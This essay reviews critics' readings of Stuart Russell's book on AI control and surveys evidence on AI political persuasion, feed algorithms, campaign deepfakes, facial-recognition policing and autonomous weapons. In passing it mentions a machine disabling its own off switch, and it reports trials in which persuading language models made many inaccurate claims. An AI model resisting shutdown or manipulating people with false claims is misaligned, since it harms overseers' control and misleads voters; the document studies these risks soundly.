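Dihal's main contention, which Mitchell leaves out, is that too many people write about superintelligence and too few about problems such as algorithmic injustice. She commends Russell's treatment of present-day ethical issues. She thinks superintelligence within our children's lifetime is a much smaller risk than a climate catastrophe or world war that leaves them rubbing sticks together for fire, but she gives no probabilities for either. At the end of chapter 6, Russell quotes Alexander's joke that sceptics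 and believers both want "a couple of bright people" to start work on the problem without any panic. Dihal agrees, as long as the emphasis is on "a few". Hanson points out that Russell is asking for far more, because he wants the whole field to stop building machines with fixed objectives.

Both Leslie and Dihal complain that Russell neglects the good AI already does, for example in forecasting the weather and detecting disease. Russell spends about four pages on benefits at the end of chapter 3. He estimates that AI able to give everyone a respectable Western standard of living would be worth about $13,500 trillion today, and he imagines a personal tutor for every child. But most of these benefits depend on human-level AI, which Leslie doubts will ever exist, so those pages were unlikely to satisfy him. The complaint is fair as far as the technology of 2019 is concerned.

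Leslie's last criticism is that the real control problem is how to rein in the people who build AI. Russell addresses this more than the criticism suggests. In chapter 10 he complains that a few young men at a software company can release a product that affects billions of people with no outside oversight, whereas a drug company has to run clinical trials. He expects the industry to resist regulation and hopes it won't take a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl to overcome that resistance. Leslie also accuses him of treating intelligence as an engineering problem. That describes chapters 7 and 8 reasonably well, but not Russell's answers to misuse and enfeeblement, which rely on police, treaties, professional standards and culture.

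### Alexander's case against the misuse chapter

Alexander admires almost everything that Leslie dislikes. He calls chapter 6, where Russell answers people who dismiss the risk from superintelligence, the highlight of the book, and he finds the work on machines that are uncertain about what humans want encouraging. He describes the chapter on misuse as "probably supposed to be an irrelevant middle chapter". He finds some of its warnings worrying but disputes four.

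Alexander starts with deepfakes. He writes that they had been around for a couple of years and had done nothing worse than let a few teenagers make pornography. He asks why a forged video should be more dangerous than a forged photograph or memo, which people have long been able to make. He dismisses the pornography too quickly, since it can seriously harm the people it depicts. He also responds more to newspapers than to Russell. His most extreme example, a fake presidential order that starts a nuclear war, comes from the Brookings Institution, and Russell's own example, the bribed senator, is much less far-fetched. Still, Russell doesn't explain why people wouldn't become as suspicious of videos as they are of photographs.

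Alexander says the best-known cases of algorithmic bias show only that an algorithm can't satisfy several conflicting definitions of fairness at once, which people can't do either. He has never seen anyone show that algorithms are generally more biased than people. This is a good reply to people who want to keep human judges and loan officers because they think humans are fairer. It is less comforting to an applicant rejected by the same algorithm at every bank, since different loan officers might have made different mistakes.

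He also doubts that automation is destroying jobs, because the evidence so far suggests it isn't. Russell answers this in the chapter with a story about house painters. With a brush one hair wide, painting a house would take thousands of years of work, so nobody would hire a painter. Wider brushes make painting affordable and create jobs. But once people have all the painting they want, even wider brushes, or robots, only reduce the number of painters. If a new tool halves the time it takes to paint a house, the trade needs one and a half times as many painters when paint jobs triple, but half as many when demand stays the same. Decades of stable employment are therefore compatible with later losses, though they don't show that losses are coming. Russell says that attempts to measure the overall effect have been inconclusive, and that he isn't qualified to judge the question, which is one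 for economists.

Alexander's remaining objection is about social media. He cites a study that found no increase in support for right-wing populism from social media use, and others that found YouTube's recommendations did not radicalise viewers, though he notes that an older version of the algorithm may have been worse. Russell is most open to criticism here, because he cites no study for his political claims. A later section covers the experimental and field evidence.

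Alexander concedes that a careful reader will find most of his objections somewhere in the chapter, but he thinks a less careful reader will remember only the alarming parts. He does not dispute the parts about surveillance and autonomous weapons, and gives them one word each in his list of the chapter's contents. He does not mention enfeeblement.

### Does the misuse chapter help the book?

Alexander worries more about how the book persuades people. He says it makes superintelligence sound so normal that he can imagine his mother nodding along. Newspapers have already taught readers to fear deepfakes and radicalisation, so Russell only has to mention them for people to agree that AI is dangerous, and can then add that future AI will be the same, but more so. Alexander suspects this is a brilliant strategy, but says it makes him nervous because if the warnings about the present turn out to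 be silly, people in 2040 may ask why they should believe the same scientists about superintelligence.

In an example with invented numbers, a reader thinks an author is equally likely to be careful or alarmist. She expects 90 per cent of a careful author's warnings to be right and half of an alarmist's, so she starts by giving his warning about superintelligence a 70 per cent chance of being right. She then checks two of his warnings about the present.

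| Warnings about the present | Chance that he is careful | Chance that the later warning is right |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 76% | 81% |
| One right, one wrong | 26% | 61% |
| Both wrong | 4% | 52% |

So claims that people can check may raise an author's credibility as well as lower it. Russell gains credibility from chapter 4 if he is right about surveillance and loses it if he is wrong about deepfakes. The table also depends on the reader judging the later warning entirely by the author's record. If she can follow the off-switch argument herself, Russell's mistakes about Facebook should matter much less.

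Alexander partly withdraws the worry because he doubts that the public punishes anyone for being wrong. Zack M. Davis, a reader, replies in the comments that accuracy matters for a better reason than reputation. If authors report the evidence that actually convinced them, readers can combine it with what else they know and make up their own minds.

The other reviews partly support Alexander's account of how the book affects readers. Library Journal's reviewer read the book as he would predict, treating autonomous weapons, surveillance and automation as "harbingers" of a conflict with superintelligent machines. But Leslie and Dihal accepted its warnings about the present while rejecting or playing down the one about superintelligence. Both were specialists with settled views, so their reactions may differ from those of readers like Alexander's mother.

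Cutting the chapter wouldn't solve the problem Alexander describes. Russell's main example connecting present harms with future ones is the social media algorithm that changes its users, and he makes his boldest claims about it in chapter 1. He doesn't use weapons in the same way. He says in chapter 4 that they are not the main threat to human survival, which the Library Journal reviewer seems to have missed. In the passages on surveillance and weapons, he warns about what people will do with machines that work, and these warnings would be worth reading even in a book that never mentioned superintelligence. Alexander's complaint is a good reason to check the evidence for each warning, but it doesn't make the chapter irrelevant.

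### Would everyone's machines keep each other honest?

Hanson and Shah raise a different doubt about misuse. Hanson objects that Russell's example of a loyal robot that steals for its owner assumes that only one person has such a robot. He argues that if nearly everyone has one, others will watch for bad behaviour and coordinate to discourage it, so smart robot servants should cause no more cheating than smart human servants do. Shah thinks the way people now penalise one another for breaking social norms might scale up by itself, though he says this depends on whether AI helps people break norms more than it helps others catch them.

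Suppose a robot can steal $100 for its owner, and she will have to return the money and pay $900 if someone detects the theft. With a 5 per cent chance of detection, the theft is worth

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 900 = $50.

If the victims' robots raise the chance of detection to 20 per cent, the owner can expect to lose $100 instead. The theft is no longer profitable once that chance passes 10 per cent.

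This works for crimes among equals who answer to the same courts. It offers little protection against a government that spies on its citizens, because that government would impose the penalties. And to catch every theft and broken rule, millions of robots would have to watch everyone, which is the sort of surveillance Russell warns about.

Hanson also finds a weakness in Russell's own proposal. To make an impartial robot easier to sell, Russell allows it some extra loyalty to its owner, perhaps in proportion to what she paid. Hanson points out that any extra weight could lead it to steal or jump queues for her. If the robot counts Harriet's interests 1.2 times as much as a stranger's, then taking something worth 100 from him and giving it to her scores

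1.2 × 100 − 100 = +20.

The robot will refrain only if the stranger loses more than 1.2 times what Harriet gains. Victims of theft often lose more than that, once you count the fear and inconvenience. But someone who loses a place in a queue loses about as much time as the queue-jumper saves, so this robot would push in whenever it could. Besides the weights, Russell would need a rule against taking advantage of people.

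### The fear of dependence

Vernon agrees with Russell that we should worry about machines more intelligent than people. But he doubts that anyone will build the uncertain machines Russell wants, because the people with enough money to build AI tend to have very definite goals. His "real fear" is that people who depend on machines will forget what it means to be human.

Vernon worries about a culture that treats decision-making as the whole of intelligence and has no place for the imagination of Jane Austen or Bach or the spiritual insight of Dante. This differs from the loss of practical skills in chapter 10, because people could suffer it and still know how to run a water treatment plant. He quotes Russell's remark that we will need to become good at being human, but finds little sense in the book of what that would involve.

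Leslie, Mitchell and Vernon all think AI researchers have too narrow an idea of intelligence, but they draw different conclusions. Leslie concludes that superintelligence is an illusion and misuse is the real issue, and Mitchell that a truly intelligent machine would have decent values. Vernon thinks the narrow idea is itself dangerous, because people may come to believe it about themselves.

Gilbey comes closest to reporting the whole argument. He says autonomous weapons and massive surveillance need more thought from society as a whole, and he ends with Forster's "The Machine Stops" and Russell's view that the remedy is cultural. But he describes the danger as a loss of autonomy to a global AI that people can no longer manage, which treats enfeeblement and loss of control as the same problem.

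### Who passed over the weapons

Mitchell, Poole, Vernon, Dihal, Turner and Keith don't discuss autonomous weapons. Keith's omission is the most surprising, because she was a senior air force officer writing for other officers, who might one day have to use these weapons or defend against them. She calls the book essential reading for anyone who cares about the future. She was struck by the idea that a machine might disable its own off switch, and she mentions the damage that simple algorithms do on social media.

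Shah, Gilbey and Library Journal mention autonomous weapons only briefly. So do TechTalks, a technology blog that reviewed the book in March 2020, and the bookseller Porchlight, which also mentions growing human incompetence.

Hanson quotes Russell as saying that it is a bad idea to build machines that can decide to kill people, and asks whether it is always bad. He says machines might make fewer mistakes and so come closer to killing only "the right people". But he leaves out the start of the sentence, where Russell says only that readers may find this obvious. He also doesn't discuss the argument from scale that follows, which a lower error rate doesn't answer.

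### Why the reviewers disagreed

Reviewers' existing beliefs about superintelligence partly explain which risks they emphasised. Leslie and Dihal doubted it was a serious prospect and turned to present harms, while Alexander, Shah and Turner took it seriously and concentrated on control. But Mitchell was as sceptical as Leslie and didn't mention misuse. Hanson thought it was far too early to work on control but still devoted most of his review to it. Sample and Vernon accepted that machines cleverer than people were a danger but came away more worried about enfeeblement.

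Expectations about timing also affected how reviewers weighed the risks. Russell guessed that superintelligence was about eighty years away but argued for preparing now, as people would for an asteroid due in 2069. Hanson thought warning about it now was more like warning people about nuclear weapons in 1500, when nobody knew enough to do anything useful. Mitchell expected general intelligence to take many decades, if not centuries. AI has since advanced much faster than these estimates implied, so timing is no longer a good reason to rank the control problem below misuse.

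A reviewer's profession is a better guide to what he or she emphasized instead of control than to whether he or she rejected the control argument. The ethicist and the researcher on stories about AI chose present harms, and the psychotherapist chose what dependence does to people. But Mitchell and Gilbey, both computer scientists, reached opposite conclusions about the control argument. There are also too few reviewers to separate the effect of profession from that of prior belief. Shah was writing for people who already knew about AI safety, and he says he skipped whatever he thought would be less useful to them.

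Reviewers generally emphasized control because the book does. Control is in the subtitle and fills most of the pages. John Naughton's *Computer Says Go*, in the Literary Review, opens with the same question as Russell's first chapter, about what happens if we succeed. Russell gives weapons and enfeeblement about three pages each, so length doesn't explain why two reviewers made enfeeblement their main fear and none chose weapons. Their positions in the book may be part of the reason. The pages on weapons come in the middle of chapter 4, between fake news and jobs, while enfeeblement comes at the end of the main text, where reviewers would read about it shortly before writing.

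## Experiments and field data on persuasion and surveillance

Since 2019, researchers have tested several of Russell's predictions on real people. One is that AI will gain power over people by tailoring messages to each individual. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which also appeared in *Science*. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults each discussed a political issue in writing with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. On average, participants moved 9.4 points towards the model's side compared with people who had no such conversation.

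In some conversations the model also received the participant's starting opinion and their written reasons for it. In others the researchers trained it on personal data, including age, gender and party, or used such data to choose between possible replies. These methods added 0.43 points on average, and none added more than one point, while other changes added much more.

| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) |
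|---|---|
| Personalising the messages | 0.43 |
| Training the model with ten times the computing power | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Using a second model to pick the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.32 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message | 2.94 to 3.60 |
| Replacing one version of GPT-4o with a later one | 3.50 |

Each extra factual claim went with a further 0.30 points, so personalising was worth about as much as one and a half more claims.

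This counts against Russell's emphasis on tailoring, but the evidence supports other parts of his account better. He imagined a system that tracks how someone responds and adjusts its next message. A model can do this in conversation without a file on the person, because she tells it her objections. Conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a fixed message, though some of that gain may come from spending longer on the subject.

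The second model in the table also resembles the automated blackmailer in chapter 4, which learns by trying things on many victims. The researchers trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds, and it chose the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, as much as one version of GPT-4o achieved. Training on what persuades people in general helped more than giving the model facts about the person it was talking to.

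### Why other studies found more

Tailoring looks stronger in some smaller studies. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) calls tailoring decisive and cites a 2025 experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, in which 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 had personal information, it was the more persuasive debater 64.4 per cent of the time, and its odds of winning agreement were 81.2 per cent higher than those of a human without the information. The two figures express the same result, because odds of 1.812 to 1 equal a probability of 64.4 per cent.

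That comparison also changes two things at once, because the human opponent lacked the information and wasn't GPT-4. Measuring the effect of tailoring alone requires comparing the same model with and without it. In Salvi's experiment, GPT-4 without the information led humans by a margin small enough to be chance, which is weak evidence that tailoring helped. The much larger British trials compared the same model with and without tailoring and found a benefit of less than half a point.

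*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) also describes the evidence as conflicting. It cites a 2024 study in which messages matched to a person's psychological profile were more persuasive than generic ones. One possible explanation for the conflict is that tailoring matters more in a short advertisement, which has room for few facts, than in a long argument. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments on charitable giving in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality altered trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on donations.

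None of these trials tested the long-term tracking that Russell describes, only what a model can do with a short profile in one sitting.

### More claims, and more false ones

The models' claims were often wrong. In the British trials, an AI checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, rated about 81 per cent of claims accurate. But when Hackenburg and colleagues told the later version of GPT-4o to argue with facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70 to 56 per cent in one study and from 82 to 72 per cent in another.

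Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model using the most persuasive combination of methods would shift people's views by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed. It would make 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7 per cent would be inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in the average condition.

False claims don't seem to make the models more persuasive, though. A model explicitly told to make things up was no more convincing than the same model without that instruction. The errors look like a by-product of producing so many claims so fast. Another training method made models more accurate without making them less persuasive, so a company that cared about the truth could probably make a model that is both, although a campaign that looks only at the polls has no reason to ask for accuracy.

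*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), reports four election trials. In one, more than 2,300 Americans talked to a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024. Two others covered the 2025 elections in Canada, with 1,530 people, and Poland, with 2,118, and the fourth concerned a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. The conversations lasted three to five rounds. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The shift was larger in Canada and Poland, at about 10 points among opposing voters, perhaps because Americans had already made up their minds about two famous candidates. Roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

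These models also relied mainly on facts and evidence, and they became much less persuasive when Lin and colleagues stopped them from using any. In all three countries, the models supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the trials, Vargiu and Nai found it uncomfortable that this happened even though the models were told to stay truthful.

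Nature Asia (2025) points out that Lin's participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. The British trials paid participants, who continued for an average of seven exchanges although they could stop after two. Paid volunteers may be more patient than voters at home. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* adds that most such research has used British and American participants and questions of public policy, so it may reveal little about other places or about fraud and blackmail.

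### AI against the best human persuaders

In a 2026 follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with professional persuaders and competitive debaters. They ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000.

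| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their gain in persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance. Debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54 words, whereas the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters.

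In the last experiment the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. This is stronger evidence than a rating on a scale because people gave money, though few people have reasons to resist giving to a well-known charity. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), by another team, found an AI advantage on immigration. Models moved opinion by 0.203 scale points on average, compared with 0.135 for human persuasion.

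AI saves labour in persuasion, as Russell expected it to in surveillance. A campaign with a good model can hold a million conversations at once, each more persuasive than a conversation with a champion debater. It doesn't need personal data to achieve this.

### Feeds switched off and on

Three experiments on real platforms bear on Russell's claim that social media feeds push people towards extremes.

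| Experiment | Users | What changed | Length | Political effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | About 23,000 and 21,000 | A chronological feed instead of the algorithmic one | Three months | None detected |
| X, 2023 | 4,965 | Random assignment to either feed | Seven weeks | Switching the algorithm on moved opinions to the right; switching it off did nothing |
| X, 2024 | 1,256 | Hostile partisan posts higher or lower in the feed | Ten days | Feelings about the other party moved by about 2 points in 100 |

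Andrew Guess and colleagues ran the 2020 experiment with Meta, which owns both platforms, and published it in Science in 2023. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political content, but their level of polarisation did not change. Critics later pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, which may have made its algorithm unusually mild.

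*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation for the null result. Nearly everyone in the Meta experiment had already spent years with the algorithm, so the experiment measured the effect of turning it off, which may be very different from the effect of first turning it on.

In 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, and about a quarter had picked the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned people to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it. Among those who had been on the chronological feed, the people who switched to the algorithmic one became more engaged with X and more conservative on current issues. Of those who switched, 25.2 per cent thought the criminal investigations into Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who stayed.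 Similarly, 40.9 per cent of those who switched had a negative view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33.4 per cent of those who stayed. Across all the questions on policy and news combined, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, which is small but clear. People who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one hardly changed.

The reason seems to be whom people followed. The algorithm showed them more posts from political activists and fewer than half as many from news organisations. Some began to follow conservative activists and kept seeing their posts whether or not the algorithm was running. After the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts in chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched to the algorithm than for people who had not.

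The Meta and X results therefore conflict less than they seem to. When Gauthier and colleagues repeated Meta's treatment by switching the algorithm off, they got Meta's result. They also measured Meta's main outcomes, partisanship and dislike of the other side, and neither changed in either direction. Their results differed from Meta's only when they used a new treatment and asked new questions. According to the University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, opinions on current issues may shift within weeks, whereas political identities may need much longer.

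That can't be the whole explanation, because dislike of the other party changed in only ten days in the 2024 experiment. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues, who published it in Science in 2025, used a browser extension to find posts expressing partisan hatred or contempt for democracy and move them up or down in the feed. People who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more felt colder. The treatment targeted the posts most likely to cause the effect, whereas switching a whole feed changes the amount of entertainment, news and argument at once, and those changes may partly cancel out.

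The evidence for Russell's claim is therefore mixed. A real feed can change people's political opinions, and the change can last after they stop using it. But Russell described algorithms driving people towards whichever extreme suits them, and X's algorithm moved people in one direction. It raised the conservative share of posts from 14.6 to 17.1 per cent and the liberal share only from 32 to 33 per cent. Republicans and independents seem to account for the shift in opinion, while Democrats barely moved. Some of those Republicans and independents moved further the way they already leaned, but the changes, such as greater worry about immigration and a lower opinion of Zelensky, fall far short of fascism, and nobody measured extremism.

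The X result also rests on about 1,200 people who had deliberately avoided the algorithm. They were older and better educated than other users. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for this, but they might also react differently in ways that were not recorded in any survey. The effects may also depend on the platform's owner. Elon Musk had bought the company the year before, but an earlier study found that its algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016.

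An experiment on individuals will also miss any effect on a whole society. If algorithmic feeds make politicians angrier and newspapers shriller, that affects everyone, including people with a chronological feed and people who have never used X, so the experiment can find no difference between two groups even though both have changed.

### Do feeds make people predictable?

Russell's more unusual claim is that algorithms get more clicks by making people easier to predict. None of the three experiments measured whether people became more predictable. X's algorithm did increase engagement, but people can click more often without becoming easier to predict.

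A proper test would measure how well a computer can predict a person's clicks. Suppose a moderate clicks on 30 per cent of political posts from each side. Always guessing "no click" will be right 70 per cent of the time. If a year later she clicks on 90 per cent of posts from one side and 5 per cent from the other, guessing that she will click only on posts from the side she favours will be right 92.5 per cent of the time on an equal mix of the two.

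A platform's own records can't easily show whether its feed makes people more predictable, because an algorithm gets better at predicting someone as it learns about her, even if she doesn't change. It can also choose posts that make her responses easier to predict. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different feeds, then show all of them the same posts at the end and train the same kind of predictor on the same amount of data about each person. Carroll, Kasirzadeh and their colleagues have used simulations to explain why a recommender that optimizes for the long run might make people more predictable, but evidence from people is still missing.

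### AI-made campaign advertisements

Deepfakes became an ordinary campaign expense in the 2026 American midterm elections. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reports that spending was more than 3,000 times the 2024 total and that 90 per cent of the advertisements came from groups affiliated with the Republicans. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, describes an earlier count, up to 11 October, of 220 videos made at least partly with AI. More than 70 per cent of them carried no notice saying so. Republicans accounted for 81 per cent of the videos and 88 per cent of the money.

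The October count came from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising and explains its method in *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026). Staff look for notices of AI use in advertisements, follow news reports and watch for signs of AI themselves, then add up the estimated spending on every advertisement they find. They warn that they must be missing some. But the total may also overstate AI's role, because a commercial with one computer-generated handshake counts in full, just like one that shows an opponent saying things they never said. Most of the money presumably bought airtime, which campaigns would have paid for anyway.

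The clearest deepfakes came from the Senate race in Texas. An advertisement for the Republican, Ken Paxton, showed his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving a speech about God and gender that he had never made. Other cases are harder to classify. PolitiFact describes fake clips of Talarico reading out posts that he had really written on X. A fact-checker who looked only at the words would have passed the clips, but Russell's proposed law against fabricating recordings of real people would have banned them.

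Spending figures don't show how many viewers believed what they saw, remembered it or voted differently. To find out, researchers could show randomly chosen people the same fake, some with a notice and some without, and ask them weeks later whether the event happened. Russell feared that fakes would leave people with unshakeable false beliefs. Travis Ridout, who helps run the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that he also worries about voters who decide not to believe anything.

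### Facial recognition and protest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) uses something close to a natural experiment. It combines data on 9,267 reported protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with government purchasing records, including 28,023 contracts between public security agencies and companies that make facial recognition software.

They first showed that police buy the technology in response to unrest. A one-standard-deviation rise in a prefecture's unrest increased its purchases by about 0.2 standard deviations the following quarter. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras. Departments that acquired the software hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. Russell predicted this saving in labour in his comparison to the Stasi.

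Testing whether the software reduces unrest was harder. Police buy it where protests happen, so places with a lot of it may have more unrest than others even if it is very effective. Beraja and colleagues got round this by using the weather, which police can't control and which affects whether people gather. They predicted how much unrest each prefecture would have from 18 weather measurements and whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. They then checked whether weather equally favourable to protest produced less unrest in places that had already bought a lot of facial recognition.

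An extra standard deviation of past purchases reduced the effect of favourable weather by about a quarter, so weather that would otherwise have brought 100 additional incidents brought about 75. When police had also bought cameras, the reduction was more than half. Cameras alone made no such difference, which suggests that surveillance has to be automated to deter many people.

AI that hospitals, schools and other public bodies bought had no clear effect on unrest, and neither did a history of past protests. This makes it less likely that well-run or modern cities simply buy more software and also have fewer protests. The estimate for police software is still imprecise, and in the simplest version its margin of error reaches almost exactly to zero. Police did not acquire the software at random either, so those who bought more may have cracked down in other ways too. A count of incidents in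 the news also can't show whether people were frightened, under arrest or content to stay at home.

Beraja and colleagues also found that companies benefited commercially from repression. Within two years of their first contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, companies had produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, many of them for commercial customers. The companies also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

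*The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an essay in the Journal of Democracy, argues that such systems learn from misleading data, because frightened people hide what they think, and that they also accuse innocent people. One contract in the Chinese records called for a system covering at least 30 million individuals. If that system searched for 3,000 organisers and wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand, it would produce about 30,000 false suspects, ten for every real one. A ruler who wants only obedience may not mind, because false accusations also discourage dissent.

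### Social credit without the algorithm

Russell's passage on scoring citizens brings to mind China's social credit system, which scholars have found to be much less automatic than the single AI-calculated score for everyone that many people outside China imagine. The government published its plan in 2014, and in 2018 Rogier Creemers of Leiden University described the result as a collection of separate projects, many of them about getting companies and individuals to obey existing rules. In 2022 Vincent Brussee, a researcher at the Berlin institute MERICS, found that the system was fragmented, made little use of digital technology and mostly dealt with businesses.

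The harshest part is a set of blacklists. People who can pay a court judgment but don't may be unable to buy plane or high-speed train tickets, and by the end of 2018 the authorities had blocked 17.5 million attempts to buy plane tickets. A court or an agency puts people on the list for a stated reason, without using an algorithm to rate their patriotism.

Some cities did try scores. In Rongcheng, on the east coast, residents started with 1,000 points, gained points for volunteering or giving to charity, and lost points for breaking rules. This is quite close to Russell's example of earning points for a hospital visit, but officials did much of the recording by hand. The scheme still needed the labour he expected AI to save, which may be one reason the scores never became a national system.

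Russell also predicted that people would be miserable beneath the outward harmony. Genia Kostka of the Free University of Berlin surveyed 2,209 Chinese internet users and reported in 2019 that 80 per cent approved of social credit. Many saw it as protection against fraud. People may not answer such a survey freely, but the result suggests that not everyone living under such a system hates it. The facial recognition contracts, which attracted far less attention abroad, are closer than social credit to what chapter 4 describes.

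### Other countries, and what Europe has banned

Russia provides an example of surveillance used for political control. Moscow's metro has a facial recognition payment system called Sfera, and Tech Policy Press reports on research saying that police have used it to identify people who had attended anti-government protests.

Democracies use similar tools, as Russell said they would. The trade publication Biometric Update reports that American border officials combine facial recognition, drones and software that tracks social media, and that their department often certifies its own compliance with the rules. In *AI, Surveillance and the Siege of Minneapolis*, Hendrix (2026) says that the authorities running an immigration operation in Minnesota also used AI and facial recognition to silence dissent and discourage people from watching federal agents. These are journalists' reports, and nobody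 has yet measured the effect on protest as Beraja and colleagues did in China.

The European Union has outlawed several of the practices in chapter 4. Since February 2025 its AI Act has banned social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, and manipulative techniques that seriously distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. It also bans building face databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet or CCTV. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

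These bans have gaps that a determined government could exploit. The Act doesn't apply to systems used only for national security or defence. With authorisation, police can still identify people afterwards from recordings, as in Moscow, if they are looking for a suspect in a particular crime, and in some countries attending a banned demonstration is a crime. The ban on manipulation would also be hard to apply to a feed that shifts opinions by 0.12 standard deviations, because someone would have to prove significant harm.

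Another European law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. The X experiment suggests that this option may do little for existing users, who would still follow the same accounts. It would protect new users much better if the platform made it their default.

### Strong effects in trials, weaker ones outside

The persuasion trials show large effects from a single conversation, yet PolitiFact found that AI played no outsized part in spreading misinformation in the 2024 American election. Both can be true because few voters then discussed the election with a model that was trying to change their minds. If 2 per cent of them had done so, and 40 per cent of the 9.4-point effect had lasted until polling day, average opinion would have moved by

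9.4 × 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.08 points,

which nobody would notice. If half of all voters had such a conversation, the same sum would give almost 2 points, enough to decide a close election. These shares are invented, but they show why reach matters more than another small improvement in persuasiveness. A campaign would still have to get people to talk to its chatbot, whereas the company behind a popular assistant already has them talking.

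The trials and the field records agree better on the source of AI's power, which so far has been quantity more than the intimate knowledge of each person that Russell feared. Knowing a great deal about someone makes an argument to them little more persuasive, and X's algorithm moved opinion by showing more conservative posts to users of both parties. In China the software reduced protest by letting police watch many people with fewer officers. Russell was right that AI would remove the limit that labour had placed on the Stasi.

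## Battlefield reports and the treaty record on autonomous weapons

Russell expected AI to remove the need for human labour in killing, as it has begun to do in surveillance. The evidence on autonomous weapons is much poorer than the evidence on persuasion or policing, because nobody tests these weapons on people in controlled trials, and most of the people who know what happened in an attack belong to one side of the war.

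An outsider also can't easily tell who chose a target. Suppose three identical drones each destroy a lorry. A pilot steered the first, the second flew to coordinates a soldier had entered before launch, and the third searched an area and picked the lorry itself. The wreckage and a bystander's video could look the same in every case. A missing radio link is weak evidence that a drone chose its own target, because a drone that flies to fixed coordinates doesn't need a link either. Investigators need the software and settings for that flight, and ideally the attacker's own records. Gerald Mako's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) points out that autonomous drones may leave no operator logs or video feeds, which makes violations harder to prove and easier to deny.

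The people who describe these weapons also have an interest in how the weapons are seen. A manufacturer may want buyers to believe a drone is autonomous and investigators to believe it isn't. The side under attack may gain support abroad if the enemy's weapons sound new and frightening.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The first famous case comes from the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitors an arms embargo for the Security Council. In 2020, the government in Tripoli, with Turkish help, drove back the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that unmanned combat aircraft "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops. It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

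The panel did not say that a robot had killed a person autonomously, though many commentators took the passage as a report of the first such killing. The "or" in the passage means that piloted aircraft may have done all the killing. The passage describes what the Kargu-2 could do, but gives no date, place or victim for any attack in which it chose the target.

A misreading made the case sound stronger. The panel mentioned "significant casualties" immediately after discussing Haftar's air-defence systems, and the grammar suggests that the phrase refers to those systems. An article from The Verge, reproduced in the International Committee of the Red Cross's casebook on the law of war, applies the phrase to Haftar's forces as a whole. Even that article notes that the panel never explicitly said the drones had killed anyone.

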